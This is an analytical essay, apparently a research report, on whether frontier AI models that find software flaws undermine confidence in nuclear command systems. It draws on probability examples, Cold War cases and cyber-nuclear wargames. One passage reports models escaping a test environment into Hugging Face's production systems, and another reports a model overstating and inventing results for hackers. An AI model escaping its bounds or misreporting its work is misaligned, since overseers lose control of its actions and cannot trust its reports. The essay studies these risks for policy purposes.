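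The government now searches the system with a comparable model that would catch 70% of such flaws, and finds nothing. This result has a 30% chance if a flaw exists and, ignoring false alarms, is certain if none does. The odds of a flaw therefore fall to about 0.032 (0.105 × 0.3), a probability of 3.1%. The government is now more confident in its system than it was before the announcement.

| What the government can do after the news | Share of such flaws it would catch | Chance of a flaw after a clean search |
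|---|---|---|
| No search | 0% | 9.5% |
| Search with a weaker model | 40% | 5.9% |
| Search with a comparable model | 70% | 3.1% |

If a search that would catch half the flaws finds none, the figure returns to exactly 5%. In general, if the news multiplies the odds of a flaw by *L*, a clean search has to be one that would catch a share of 1 − 1/*L* to cancel it, so more alarming news requires a better search. If the news multiplied the odds by five, the search would have to catch 80% of such flaws for the government to be as confident as before.

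The catch rate is the least certain number in the example. Nobody can measure it directly on a secret system, because that would require knowing how many flaws the search missed. The government could plant flaws and see how many the model found, but the planted flaws might be easier to find than real ones. If the model caught only 30%, the answer would be 6.9% instead of 3.1%. Searching again with the same model would help less than the formula suggests, because it would probably miss the same flaws again. The government would also have to redo the estimate if a better foreign model came out next spring.

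A flaw is also only one of the six conditions that an attack on nuclear command has to meet. If each of the other five independently has a 50% chance of being met, an attacker with a usable flaw succeeds about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). The news then raises the total risk of a successful attack from about 0.16% to 0.30%, an increase that is unlikely to tempt anyone to start a nuclear war. But a leader who heard only that the risk had nearly doubled might worry more than these figures justify.

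### States without a comparable model

By this reasoning, only the countries with the best models can reassure themselves about their deterrents. Woodward and Rogoyski write that two countries, the United States and China, host the frontier developers and control about 90% of the computing power for such systems. The other seven nuclear-armed states depend on foreign models to varying degrees. Axios reports that British intelligence agencies can use Mythos Preview through AISI, but the June directive showed that Washington can withdraw access within days, even from allies.

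Even access to a foreign company's model might not help much. To search its launch software for flaws with a model that runs on Anthropic's servers, Pakistan would have to send that software to an American company, which no sensible government would do. Pakistan would need a model it could run on its own isolated computers, and for most states that means an open-weight one.

States that rely on open-weight models are some months behind the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in July 2026 the Chinese model Kimi K3 gained full control in none of the 41 cases in ExploitBench, while the best closed models averaged about 20. By December, its successor performed about as well as Mythos 5 on AISI's network tests. A state that relied on these models could therefore catch up with last summer's frontier, but its strongest rivals would have newer models by then, and the flaws it missed might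 be the ones that only those newer models could find.

Lindsay thought the most dangerous pairing was a state with a small arsenal and weak cyber defences facing a stronger nuclear power with excellent hackers. In 2019 he rated the cyber-nuclear risk from rivals as high for North Korea, moderate for the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan, and low for Britain, France, India and Israel. Frontier models might change some of these ratings. India's low rating looks less certain now that China produces some of the best models and India has to rely on models made elsewhere. This is only an inference, because his ratings also depended on arsenals, military plans and the quality of each country's defences.

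Countries outside Project Glasswing still get some of its benefits. When a member fixes a flaw in Linux or a popular router, anyone can install the fix, including the Russian and Pakistani armed forces. They gain much less where their command systems use purpose-built software that no Western company maintains. Woodward and Rogoyski also stress that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords. A state can fix many of these without a frontier model.

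### Why reassurance is hard

The *cybersecurity dilemma*, a term from Buchanan's 2017 book, is the problem that intrusions or capabilities acquired for defence look like preparation for attack. Lindsay applies it to nuclear command. One state might break into another's network only to check that its deterrent works, which would normally make both sides safer. But the victim cannot know that the code is harmless. Stuxnet, for example, began as a reconnaissance tool and later interfered with valves and rotors. The victim may therefore assume that the code is meant for an attack, especially if it thinks that attacking a command system is easier than defending one.

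Lindsay rates this path to nuclear use as "possible", a lower rating than "plausible", because a frightened government would still need a reason to fire. Finding the intrusion in peacetime would mainly make the next crisis more dangerous.

Frontier models extend the dilemma to governments that have not broken into anything. A state that obtains a model to search its own command software for flaws can also use it to search its rival's. If both states use the same commercial component, a flaw that one finds in its own systems also exists in the other's. The American government uses the *vulnerabilities equities process* to decide whether to tell the maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. In the ChinaTalk interview, Buchanan compares Project Glasswing to a private version of this process. Foreign governments can see which flaws a company repairs but not which ones an intelligence agency has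 kept.

Models have also attacked systems that their developers never meant them to reach. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had got out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards for the test, and Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who did so and failed to isolate the models. If a similar accident let a model into a military network that also carried nuclear messages, the developer might truthfully say that no government had ordered it, but the victim would have little reason to believe this during a crisis.

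A government accused of secretly preparing an attack has no good way to prove its innocence. It would deny the accusation whether or not it was true, so a denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the 9.5% in the example. Revealing an exploit and helping the rival repair the flaw would be more convincing, but it would also confirm that the rival was right to worry about its system and might make it wonder how many other flaws there were.

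A cyber threat is credible only if it contains enough detail for the target to check it, but that detail also lets the target repair the flaw. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the *cyber commitment problem*. A zero-day may sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars, but it is worth almost nothing once everyone knows about it. States therefore have good reason to hide cyber capabilities until they use them, whereas they can display nuclear weapons to prevent a war.

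This secrecy can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid. Suppose two nuclear states dispute a territory, and the first has secretly disabled the second's command system. The first expects an 80% chance of winning a war and losses equal to 20% of the territory's value, so war is worth 60% of the territory to it. The second still believes that it can retaliate and that the first would never dare to fight, so it offers the first only 20%. The first prefers war to this offer. If both knew the facts, they could agree to give the first more than 60%, but the first cannot reveal what it has done without losing its advantage.

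Gartzke and Lindsay consider this hidden kind of attack more dangerous than one the victim discovers. A state that learns its position is weak may compromise, while one that doesn't know will keep bluffing. Public news about frontier models might therefore improve stability by making some governments more cautious in a crisis. CSIS, by contrast, argues that the mere existence of cyberattacks can create doubt and tempt a state to use its weapons before it loses them. The reaction probably depends largely on timing, because a government that becomes worried in peacetime can investigate, while one that becomes worried after the shooting has started may think it has no time to.

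In *Conceal or Reveal?* (2019), the political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that a state's choice to show or hide a secret capability depends on how easily it could replace the capability and whether the adversary could counter it. Exploits against a nuclear command system would usually be worth hiding because they are hard to replace and easy to counter once known. Better models could make them easier to replace. A government that expected to find another flaw soon would have less to lose by revealing one, though it would still have to get back into an isolated network.

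A company's announcement also avoids part of the commitment problem. When Anthropic shows that its model can find flaws in every major operating system, it demonstrates a general ability without using up any exploit the NSA may have. Buchanan thinks such a model has "some brandishing value", or perhaps even deterrent value, for the country that has it. The United States gets this benefit whether it wants it or not, and can't easily give it up because a rival couldn't check that American intelligence had stopped using such models.

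The attacker might wrongly believe that it has disabled its rival's forces and can safely strike. Lindsay calls this "counterforce overconfidence" and lists it among the ways cyber operations could lead to nuclear use. AI could make it more likely. Woodward and Rogoyski note that in the espionage campaign of 2025, the model overstated its findings and invented some results, so the hackers had to check its work. They could check whether a stolen password worked, but an attacker could not safely check whether a nuclear command system would fail when the order came.

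### Doubt about North Korea's missile tests

North Korea may already have faced this kind of uncertainty. The New York Times reported in 2017 that the United States had been running a secret cyber campaign against North Korea's missiles. Military planners call such methods *left of launch* because they take effect before the missile leaves the ground. Lindsay writes only that the United States "may have" carried out the operations. CSIS says public information shows that the United States has tried to counter the missiles with cyberattacks since at least 2014, but finds "no concrete evidence" that these attacks caused any of the failed tests.

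A failed test is weak evidence of sabotage because new missiles often fail without it. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of North Korea's tests would fail without interference and 80% would fail with it. Each failure multiplies the odds of sabotage by only 1.33 (0.8/0.6). An engineer who initially put the probability of sabotage at 10% would put it at about 32% after five failures in a row. This calculation treats the failures as independent, but a single design flaw, such as a bad valve, could cause all five.

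Successful tests would be more informative, because with the same numbers a success is half as likely under sabotage (20% rather than 40%). Two successes would bring the suspicion back to about 10%. But this assumes that the attacker interferes with every test. A patient attacker might let the tests succeed and save the sabotage for a war, in which case a success would be little evidence against sabotage.

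CSIS argues that the consequences for stability are the same whether or not American hackers caused the failures, because North Korean leaders must now consider the possibility. This is somewhat overstated, since a government with proof knows which part to repair, while one with only a suspicion must decide how much of its force to rebuild. North Korea did keep testing missiles. Lindsay suggests that a target that discovers attempted sabotage in peacetime might even be more confident later, because it would improve its defences and conclude that its enemy was reluctant to use force.

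The reports about North Korea described a campaign against that country's missiles, and such a campaign could explain the missiles' visible failures. Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, described no military target, and no nuclear force has visibly malfunctioned since. The model should therefore cause much less suspicion in any particular country, although it gives more countries a reason to be suspicious.

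### Whether the demonstrations add much

Nuclear planners knew about the threat from skilled attackers before Anthropic described it. According to the official history that Gartzke and Lindsay quote, a US Air Force group reported in 1979 that American warning and communications systems were "fragile" and exposed to electronic countermeasures and sabotage. Lindsay notes that in 2013 the head of Strategic Command told the Senate he was "very concerned" about a cyberattack on nuclear command. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* adds that states have developed cyber capabilities against nuclear systems while modernising their own.

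A planner who already assumed that the NSA could find such flaws should react very little to a model that can also find them. If the news is only 1.1 times as likely when the flaw exists as when it doesn't, the 5% in the example rises to about 5.5%. This objection is serious and probably applies best to the United States, Russia and China, which have spent decades preparing for one another's spies. It is less convincing for a government that had counted on its enemies having only a few people good enough to attack its systems, because a model can do some of those people's work thousands of times over.

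A public announcement also reveals little about what an intelligence agency has. Buchanan points out that a government that wanted to attack would keep such a model quiet so that nobody would look for the flaws. Project Glasswing does the opposite, and each repair may destroy an exploit that some agency was saving. On this view, the announcement should slightly reassure foreign governments about commercial software, and they should instead fear the tools they have not heard about. But they may still worry about flaws that have been found but not yet repaired, and about flaws that nobody reports.

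The people who raise the alarm often have something to gain from it. Gartzke and Lindsay find sceptics generally persuasive when they say that government agencies and security companies have a financial interest in exaggerating cyberwar. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that AI companies, which need enormous investment, have mixed their product launches with announcements that spread "Fear, Uncertainty and Doubt". Buchanan's connection with Anthropic is another reason for caution. However, a flaw can be real even if the company reporting it has a commercial motive. Other companies confirmed and repaired many of the bugs, and AISI tested the models independently.

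Some commentary goes well beyond those results. Krishnan (2026) titles his piece *Anthropic's Nuclear Bomb*, and Goldstein calls the model potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history. Published tests support a more modest claim about software that the model can read and run. The exaggeration can still matter, because a military analyst in Islamabad who cannot test the model has to rely partly on what Americans write about it.

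No official in China, Russia, India or Pakistan appears to have said publicly that a foreign frontier model threatens their country's nuclear command system, and few experts there seem to have written about it. *US spy agency loses access to key AI tool*, which Russia Herald reposted from the Russian state broadcaster RT, reported that the NSA had been using Mythos 5 to find software weaknesses. However, the article was a summary of an American newspaper's story about a dispute in Washington.

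In November 2024 Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that AI must never replace human judgement in decisions to use nuclear weapons, as Shanahan recalls. This is China's best-known official position, but it covers a state's own command system, not the use of AI to attack another state's. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, has warned that frontier AI could speed up both cyberattacks and cyber defence, according to DiMolfetta.

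These governments' silence is weak evidence that they are unworried. A state that feared its retaliation might fail would have good reason to hide that fear, because admitting it could encourage an attack. Changes in how the state deploys and controls its weapons would be better evidence of its level of concern, though they could have other causes.

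## How governments respond to doubt about their command systems

A government that doubts whether its launch order would get through can add backups, build more weapons, raise its alert level, plan to launch on warning of an attack, or arrange for its forces to retaliate without a new order. It can also strike first, but that is the most dangerous choice and the last resort.

| Response | How it might help | Main risk |
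|---|---|---|
| More backups | An order has more routes to the forces | High cost, and more places that could send an unauthorised order |
| More weapons | More of them survive an attack | Rivals build more too, and the order can still fail |
| Higher alert | Weapons are harder to catch and quicker to fire | Rivals see preparation for an attack, and accidents become more likely |
| Launch on warning | Missiles leave before warheads land | A false alarm starts a war |
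| Pre-delegation | Commanders can retaliate if the capital goes silent | A mistaken or disobedient commander fires |
| Automatic retaliation | An attacker gains little by silencing the leaders | A faulty sensor or program starts a war |
| Striking first | The order goes out while it still can | The enemy's surviving weapons retaliate |

### More backups and more weapons

Adding radio links and command posts is the least dangerous response because it threatens nobody. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* rates duplicate hubs as the safest option and the most expensive. Defending a few important hubs very well is cheaper, but a government can't easily prove that such defences will hold, so it may go on doubting them. New backups must also not share a flaw with the old ones.

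Building more weapons is a poor way to address doubt about command. In the earlier example of 100 weapons that depend on a single order, about 49 arrive if the order gets through and none if it doesn't. Doubling the force raises the 49 to 98 but doesn't change the chance that none arrive. Rivals would also see the new missiles but not the worry about software that led to them, and might respond with more missiles of their own.

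A state can sometimes repair the weakness. In the 1960s, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. Green and Long (2017) recount in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* that a spy ring revealed it, after which the United States lost some of its tracking ability for years. The Soviet Union could respond this way because its spies had told it what was wrong. News that a foreign AI model can find flaws in well-tested software does not identify what a government needs to repair, so the government may change its posture instead.

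### Higher alert and launch on warning

Raising the alert level means sending submarines to sea, moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons and loading bombers. This makes the weapons harder to destroy and keeps crews ready in case an order arrives late. It can also show determination. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that contests between nuclear powers depend more on a "balance of nerves" than on the balance of forces, and a government that privately doubts its command system may be especially keen to look resolute.

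However, an adversary sees roughly what it would expect to see before an attack. In November 1983, Soviet forces in East Germany loaded nuclear bombs onto fighter jets and prepared them for "immediate use", according to The War Zone's *New Docs Show 1983 NATO Exercise Led To The Soviets Arming 100 Jets*. They were reacting to Able Archer, NATO's annual exercise for its command posts and communications, though NATO was not planning an attack. Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

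Alerts can also cause accidents without any action by an adversary. Until 1968 the United States kept bombers carrying hydrogen bombs in the air, and crashes in Spain and Greenland scattered plutonium but caused no nuclear explosion.

Launch on warning requires the command system to work only for the first few minutes of an attack, before any warheads land. This appeals to a government that expects missiles to destroy its command posts. It protects much less against hacking, because malicious code could be in place before the first missile is launched. It also makes the decision to launch depend on the warning sensors, which may also have flaws.

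False warnings have occurred without any hacker. According to the official history that Gartzke and Lindsay cite, NORAD has received false signs of a launch from faulty computer components, loose circuits and a training tape of a nuclear war that someone loaded into the live system. Its staff caught each mistake. Suppose a country has one serious false alarm every ten years and its officers recognise 99% of them in time. Over 30 years, the chance that at least one false alarm leads to a launch is about 3% (1 − 0.99³). If a policy of rapid launch leaves less time for checking and the officers catch only 95%, the chance rises to about 14%. Officers who suspect hacking may dismiss more false alarms, but they may also dismiss a real attack.

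### Retaliation without a live order

Pre-delegation is an old answer to the fear of losing contact with the capital. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower gave some senior American commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. An attacker could no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president. But more people could start a nuclear war, and some of them would have to decide with very little information. If a commander has orders to fire when he loses contact with the capital, he could mistake an ordinary communications failure for the result of an attack.

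In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters by hand to the commanders of the four missile submarines, telling them what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters stay sealed in a safe on board, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The possible instructions reportedly include retaliating, not retaliating, using the commander's own judgement and joining an allied navy.

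A hacker can't alter a handwritten letter in a submarine's safe. The weak point is the decision to open it, because the commander has to infer from silence that the government is gone. The crew reportedly makes a series of checks first, and one of them is said to be whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. To cause a mistake, an attacker would therefore have to silence many unrelated signals, probably for days. The commander can wait that long because the submarine is hard to find, whereas a country whose weapons sit in known silos would have less time.

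The Soviet Union built a more elaborate system called Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand. Work began in 1974 and the system entered service in 1985. Valery Yarynich, a retired colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear command, described it to Western researchers roughly as follows:

1. In a crisis, senior leaders switch the system on. In normal times it cannot start a launch.
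2. Sensors look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, shocks in the ground, radiation and changes in air pressure.
3. The system checks whether it can still reach the General Staff, the high command in Moscow.
4. If there have been explosions and nobody answers, launch authority passes to a few officers in a deep bunker.
5. The officers can fire special rockets that carry radio transmitters instead of warheads. As the rockets cross the country, they broadcast launch orders to the missiles that are left.

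On this account, Perimeter was only partly automatic, because people in the bunker still had to act. Some other accounts describe it as fully automatic. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that the system was still in service.

A cyberattack that cut off the General Staff would satisfy one of Perimeter's conditions, and a crisis severe enough to provoke such an attack might already have led the leaders to switch the system on. Only the explosion sensors and the officers would then remain as safeguards. To cause a false launch, an attacker would have to deceive several kinds of sensor at once, which is difficult. But cutting off the high command would be far less dangerous in a country without such a system, where losing contact means only that no order goes out.

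Yarynich thought Perimeter made the world safer. A Soviet leader who received an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a good argument, and it applies to hacking too, because a leader who trusts the backup has less reason to fire on warning. But Moscow kept the system secret, and it became widely known in the West only in 1993. Perimeter could reassure Soviet leaders, but it could hardly discourage an American attack on their command system if American leaders didn't know it existed. Green and Long illustrate this with the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*, which ensures retaliation but deters nobody because the Soviets have not yet announced it.

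### Canopy Wing and the Soviet fear of a surprise attack

Canopy Wing, the American programme against Soviet command, is the best-known historical case of a government learning that a rival had planned to silence its forces. An East German intelligence officer obtained classified documents about it, allegedly from a source inside NATO. Gartzke and Lindsay list what they are said to have contained:

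- microscopic carbon fibres and chemicals to short-circuit communications and weapon systems;
- jamming immediately before an attack, so that the Soviet Union could not counterattack;
- precision weapons to destroy hardened command bunkers;
- computer-simulated voices to give false orders to aircraft and submarines;
- the transmitters of Radio Free Europe and other stations as sources of interference.

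Gartzke and Lindsay infer that the programme was meant to support a first strike. Jamming alone would have achieved little, because the Soviet forces would have recovered, expected an attack and fixed the weakness. The United States could have used the methods only once, and only together with an attack on the weapons. This reasoning is sound, but it rests on purported documents, and a written plan doesn't show that the methods would have worked.

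The East Germans' "ice-cold shivers" were therefore understandable. Green and Long explain that Washington had good reason to hide the programme, because the Soviets could have repaired the weaknesses fairly easily. They add that the Soviets may have done so for their strategic nuclear forces in the mid-1980s. If so, the discovery led to a repair. Perimeter cannot have been a response to the discovery, because its design work had started years earlier.

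The documents would have reached people who were already frightened. The Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* concludes that American arms policy led Soviet leaders to believe that Washington wanted to blackmail them or defeat them in a nuclear war. A CIA historical study (1997) adds that American naval and air operations near the Soviet Union used concealment and deception to get past its early-warning systems. New American missiles in Europe would soon be able to reach Soviet command posts within minutes.

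In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, announced a secret programme called RYaN to detect preparations for a surprise nuclear attack. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes the programme from the files of the KGB's East German partner. The KGB created 300 posts for the work and listed 292 warning signs, including activity in the White House car park. Agents also had orders to watch blood bank stocks. By 1986 the East Germans could monitor 226 of the signs to some degree.

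A list of 226 signs is bound to produce false alarms. If each sign independently had a 1% chance of appearing on any given day for an innocent reason, at least one would appear on about 90% of days (1 − 0.99²²⁶). Schaefer and colleagues found no evidence that either service had settled how many signs would amount to a warning. Soviet officers abroad also had to report alarming information even when they didn't believe it. Their reports frightened Moscow into asking for more, a pattern the defector Oleg Gordievsky called a vicious circle.

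Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer, thinks RYaN was meant to let the Soviet Union strike first, although KGB cables referred to retaliation. Soviet leaders' private remarks were calmer than the cables or their speeches. Yuri Andropov, who launched RYaN as head of the KGB, told his East German counterpart in 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but was not willing to start one. Two years later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told colleagues he did not think the Americans would dare to use nuclear missiles without sufficient reason. Frightened Soviet leaders spied more, armed aircraft and built a backup, but they did not attack.

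### When striking first would pay

In 1987 Ashton Carter, later the American defence secretary, warned that governments might fear for their command systems so much that they "take seriously the need to strike first". *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes him as an example of a view many scholars share.

Suppose that being struck first would cost a country *A*, that striking first and suffering retaliation would cost *B*, and that its leaders see a chance *p* of being attacked if they wait. If peace costs nothing, waiting has an expected cost of *pA*, while striking costs *B* for certain. Striking first pays only if

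pA > B, or p > B/A

If *A* = 100 and *B* = 80, *p* must exceed 0.8, so the leaders would have to be more than 80% sure that an attack was coming.

Doubt about its command system does not by itself make a government nearly that sure. It can raise *p*, because a rival that thinks it has prevented retaliation has less to fear. Suppose the rival would attack in 5% of serious crises if it expected retaliation and in 30% if it did not. A government that thought there was a 50% chance that the rival had disabled its command system would put *p* at 17.5%, and a government that was certain would put it at 30%. The doubt may also raise *A* a little, since a country that can't retaliate has to accept its enemy's terms. But even with *A* = 110, *p* would have to exceed about 73%.

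Pre-delegation is much easier to justify. Suppose it restores the rival's fear of retaliation but adds a 1% chance of an accidental war that costs 100. The expected costs for the government with an even chance of a disabled system are then:

| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 17.5% × 100 | 17.5 |
| Strike first | certain | 80 |
| Pre-delegate and tell the rival | 5% × 100 + 1% × 100 | 6 |
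| Pre-delegate secretly | 17.5% × 100 + 1% × 100 | 18.5 |

Pre-delegation is better than waiting as long as the added risk of accident is below 12.5 percentage points, and a similar calculation favours putting forces on alert. Doubt is therefore likely to change how a state controls its weapons long before it leads the state to use them. The choice is still dangerous, because a 1% risk in each crisis adds up to nearly 10% over ten crises, and if both sides make the same choice, each is also exposed to the other's accidents. Secret pre-delegation only adds to the danger here, although leaders might want it anyway to be sure of revenge.

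The calculation assumes that waiting leads either to a nuclear attack or to peace. A country that is losing a conventional war faces something worse than peace. If that outcome costs *C*, striking first pays when

p > (B − C)/(A − C)

*p* must exceed 0.6 when *C* = 50, but only a third when *C* = 70. The same doubt about command is therefore much more dangerous in a country that expects to be defeated, such as North Korea.

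An exploit against the enemy's command system can lower the threshold even further, because it reduces *B*. Suppose a first strike leads to a loss of 10 if the exploit prevents retaliation and 80 if it fails. A leader who is 90% confident in the exploit expects a loss of 17, so striking first looks better than waiting once *p* exceeds 17%. If the exploit actually has only a 50% chance of working, the expected loss is 45, and striking when *p* is between 17% and 45% is a terrible mistake. A government that holds an exploit could therefore be more dangerous than one whose own command system is vulnerable.

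### What governments have threatened

Several governments try to deter attacks on their command systems by suggesting they might respond with nuclear weapons. The first Trump administration said in its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in extreme circumstances, which could include significant non-nuclear attacks on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. This passage doesn't mention cyberattacks but could cover them. The Biden administration dropped the list from its 2022 review and referred more generally to a narrow range of attacks with strategic effects, which would presumably still include an attack that disabled nuclear command.

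Under its 2020 policy on nuclear deterrence, Russia might use nuclear weapons if enemy action against critical government or military sites would disrupt its nuclear response. The official English version calls this action an "attack", but the Russian word, *vozdeistvie*, is broader and could cover a cyber operation. Russia kept this condition in its 2024 policy but loosened others. Conventional aggression previously had to threaten the existence of the state to meet the conditions for a nuclear response, but now it need only pose a critical threat to Russia's sovereignty or territory. Both policies also allow for nuclear use if Russia has reliable information about a missile launch against it, which keeps launch on warning available.

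North Korea's 2022 law goes furthest, requiring a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan made in advance, if an attack endangers the command system over its nuclear forces. The law also allows nuclear use in response to a non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, or when the leaders judge that such an attack is coming. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* notes that another clause permits a nuclear strike to take "the initiative in war". Outsiders don't know whether "automatically" means launch by a machine or launch under standing orders, or is only a threat.

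China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first under any circumstances, which would rule out a nuclear response to a cyberattack. Some foreign analysts doubt that China would keep this promise after a serious attack on its nuclear forces.

The American and Russian texts present nuclear use only as a possibility, so both governments can still choose to do nothing. That is probably wise, because a nuclear response to the discovery of malicious code would be wildly disproportionate, and few people would believe a threat of one. The drawback of this vagueness is that none of the texts specifies whether spying on a command system could prompt a nuclear response, or what happens if the intruder entered a dual-use network by mistake. A threat also deters only attackers who expect the victim to identify them.

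North Korea's version should deter more strongly if rivals believe it. It would also be the most dangerous in a false alarm, because a power failure or a criminal's malware could look like an attack on the command system.

### What players did in the cyber-nuclear wargames

Schneider and colleagues tested how people respond to these pressures in wargames with 580 players in 115 teams. They ran the games at places including the US Naval War College, MIT, Stanford and Sandia National Laboratories, and in Norway, Thailand and Argentina. About 71% of the players were American, and 56% had at least fifteen years of professional experience. About 15% called themselves cyber experts, and 16% had similar nuclear expertise.

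Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State. Its neighbour, Other State, had equal forces and had stirred up a revolt in a disputed region. In the first scenario, Other State claimed the region and threatened to use any means to keep it. In the second, it invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from sixteen possible actions, and players then filled in individual surveys. Teams did not play against a live opponent, and their first plan did not affect the second scenario.

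The researchers randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had an exploit against Other State's nuclear command, and teams in the second learned that Other State had one against theirs. Both conditions applied to the third group and neither to the fourth. The descriptions of the two exploits were almost identical. Each exploit had a high probability of success and would cut off the victim's ability to launch, but nobody knew how long the disruption or the access would last.

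| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 1 | Used the exploit, scenario 2 | Used nuclear weapons, scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 45% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | about half as often | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | had none | had none | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 81% of teams went on nuclear alert and 9% used nuclear weapons. All the teams that used them had an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to go on alert.

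Knowing about a vulnerability mostly made players cautious. Among those who had a vulnerability but no exploit, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint. Some thought their weapons might not work, and one wrote of doubts that "our nuclear deterrence was real". In the plans, no team gave fear about the vulnerability as its reason for using nuclear weapons.

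But many teams responded to the vulnerability with pre-delegation or automation. One team, which also had an exploit, authorised lower commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to inform Other State. Another wanted to emphasise "dead hand orders". In a game that lasted about three hours, these players were trying to solve the problem that Perimeter addressed.

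Having an exploit made players bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described plans to disable Other State's nuclear forces. Twenty relied on the cyberattack alone, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and four planned only other kinds of attack. Many players considered the exploit less escalatory than other weapons because it was covert. Just over 30% of the teams that had no exploit included one in their plans anyway, though they had no information about whether it would work.

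The groups are small. If all four were about the same size, the 21% is roughly six teams and the 11% is three, so the difference could easily be chance. It is less likely to be chance that all nine or so teams that used nuclear weapons had an exploit. If the exploit made no difference, the probability of this would be about 1 in 500 (0.5⁹).

Teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used nuclear weapons less often than teams with only an exploit, which fits the finding that a vulnerability encourages caution. Under the first-strike calculation, they should have been the most tempted to use nuclear weapons, because they had a reason to fear attack and a way to limit retaliation. They did use their exploit most often in the second scenario, and some said they did so because of the vulnerability.

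Schneider and colleagues speak of overconfidence, though the game partly created the confidence by giving the exploit a high probability of success. They deliberately made the exploit unrealistically powerful to test whether even the worst case would matter. Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the teams that invented an exploit, and from players who believed in their own exploit while playing down an equally well-described threat to themselves. Real leaders might be more careful, since no one in the game would die if the exploit failed, but they might also have an adviser who can point to what the latest AI model has done to commercial software.

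The vulnerable teams' restraint may not fully carry over either. Their players knew that a powerful exploit existed and often concluded that a launch would fail. A government that still trusted its system but expected to lose it soon would have a stronger reason to act quickly.

### Whether the record of cyber incidents covers nuclear systems

The restraint of vulnerable teams is consistent with other wargames, surveys and studies of real cyber incidents, which have found little escalation. In one survey experiment, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider found that Americans were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional attack with the same effects.

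*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* collects several explanations for this restraint, and they don't all apply to nuclear command:

- **Cyberattacks usually do limited and temporary damage.** A brief failure of nuclear command could coincide with a first strike, so the victim might not be able to wait for repairs.
- **Exploits are hard to build and maintain.** This should make attacks on nuclear command rare. It also gives an attacker who has an exploit a reason to use it before it stops working.
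- **Cyberattacks don't provoke the emotions that bombs do.** This may matter less in nuclear command, where a handful of officials would learn of the intrusion and the public might never hear about it.
- **Civilian and military networks depend on each other, so attackers risk harming themselves.** This could protect systems that share commercial infrastructure, but an isolated nuclear network has fewer such links.

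There are also very few relevant cases. If 1,000 ordinary incidents had produced no escalation, we could be fairly confident that the chance of escalation was below about 0.3% per incident, because a higher rate would have produced at least one escalation 95% of the time. With five incidents, the same reasoning only rules out a chance above about 45%. There are no public cases of attacks on nuclear command during a war between nuclear powers, and the reported campaign against North Korea's missile tests took place in peacetime.

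There may be few cases because governments have considered attacking nuclear command too dangerous. If so, the calm record of ordinary hacking is weak evidence of what would happen if they began to attack it. Surveys are limited in a different way, because respondents choose calmly between options as individuals, whereas Lindsay warns that an attack on nuclear command could cause organisational breakdown and confused decisions during a crisis.

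Most of this research is also about how victims respond, while the wargames suggest that the greater danger comes from what attackers do next. In a non-nuclear example from February 2022, Russian hackers disabled thousands of modems on a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, about an hour before Russian troops entered Ukraine. Ukraine did not escalate in response to the hack, which fits the reassuring record, but the attack was meant to help the invasion succeed.

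## Whether defenders can find and repair the flaws first

The owner of a nuclear command system can search it for flaws with the same kind of model an attacker would use, and has several advantages over the attacker. The owner already has the source code and designs, which an attacker would have to steal, and can build an exact replica of the system and crash it as often as needed. The owner also controls who enters the building and what connects to the network. Some flaws can be made useless to an attacker without being found, for example by deleting a function that nobody needs.

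Most of the defenders' difficulties arise after they find a flaw. Much of the equipment is old, every change needs approval, suppliers write some of the code, and the newest AI models may not be available on classified networks.

### What auditors and testers have found

The most detailed public audits concern warheads rather than command systems. In *Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity* (2022), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) examined whether the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and the contractors that run its sites had adopted six basic practices, such as assigning responsibility for cybersecurity. The NNSA and its contractors had not fully adopted them for office computers, factory equipment or the computing associated with the weapons themselves.

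GAO made nine recommendations, including continuous monitoring and closer supervision of subcontractors. The NNSA agreed with them, but GAO reported in a follow-up that the agency had not fully carried out any by May 2023. This suggests that a nuclear agency can take a long time to act on weaknesses it has acknowledged, though none of it shows that anyone could have interfered with a warhead.

The US defence authorisation act for 2018 requires the heads of Strategic Command and Cyber Command to assess every year whether nuclear command systems could keep working through a cyberattack, but the results are not public.

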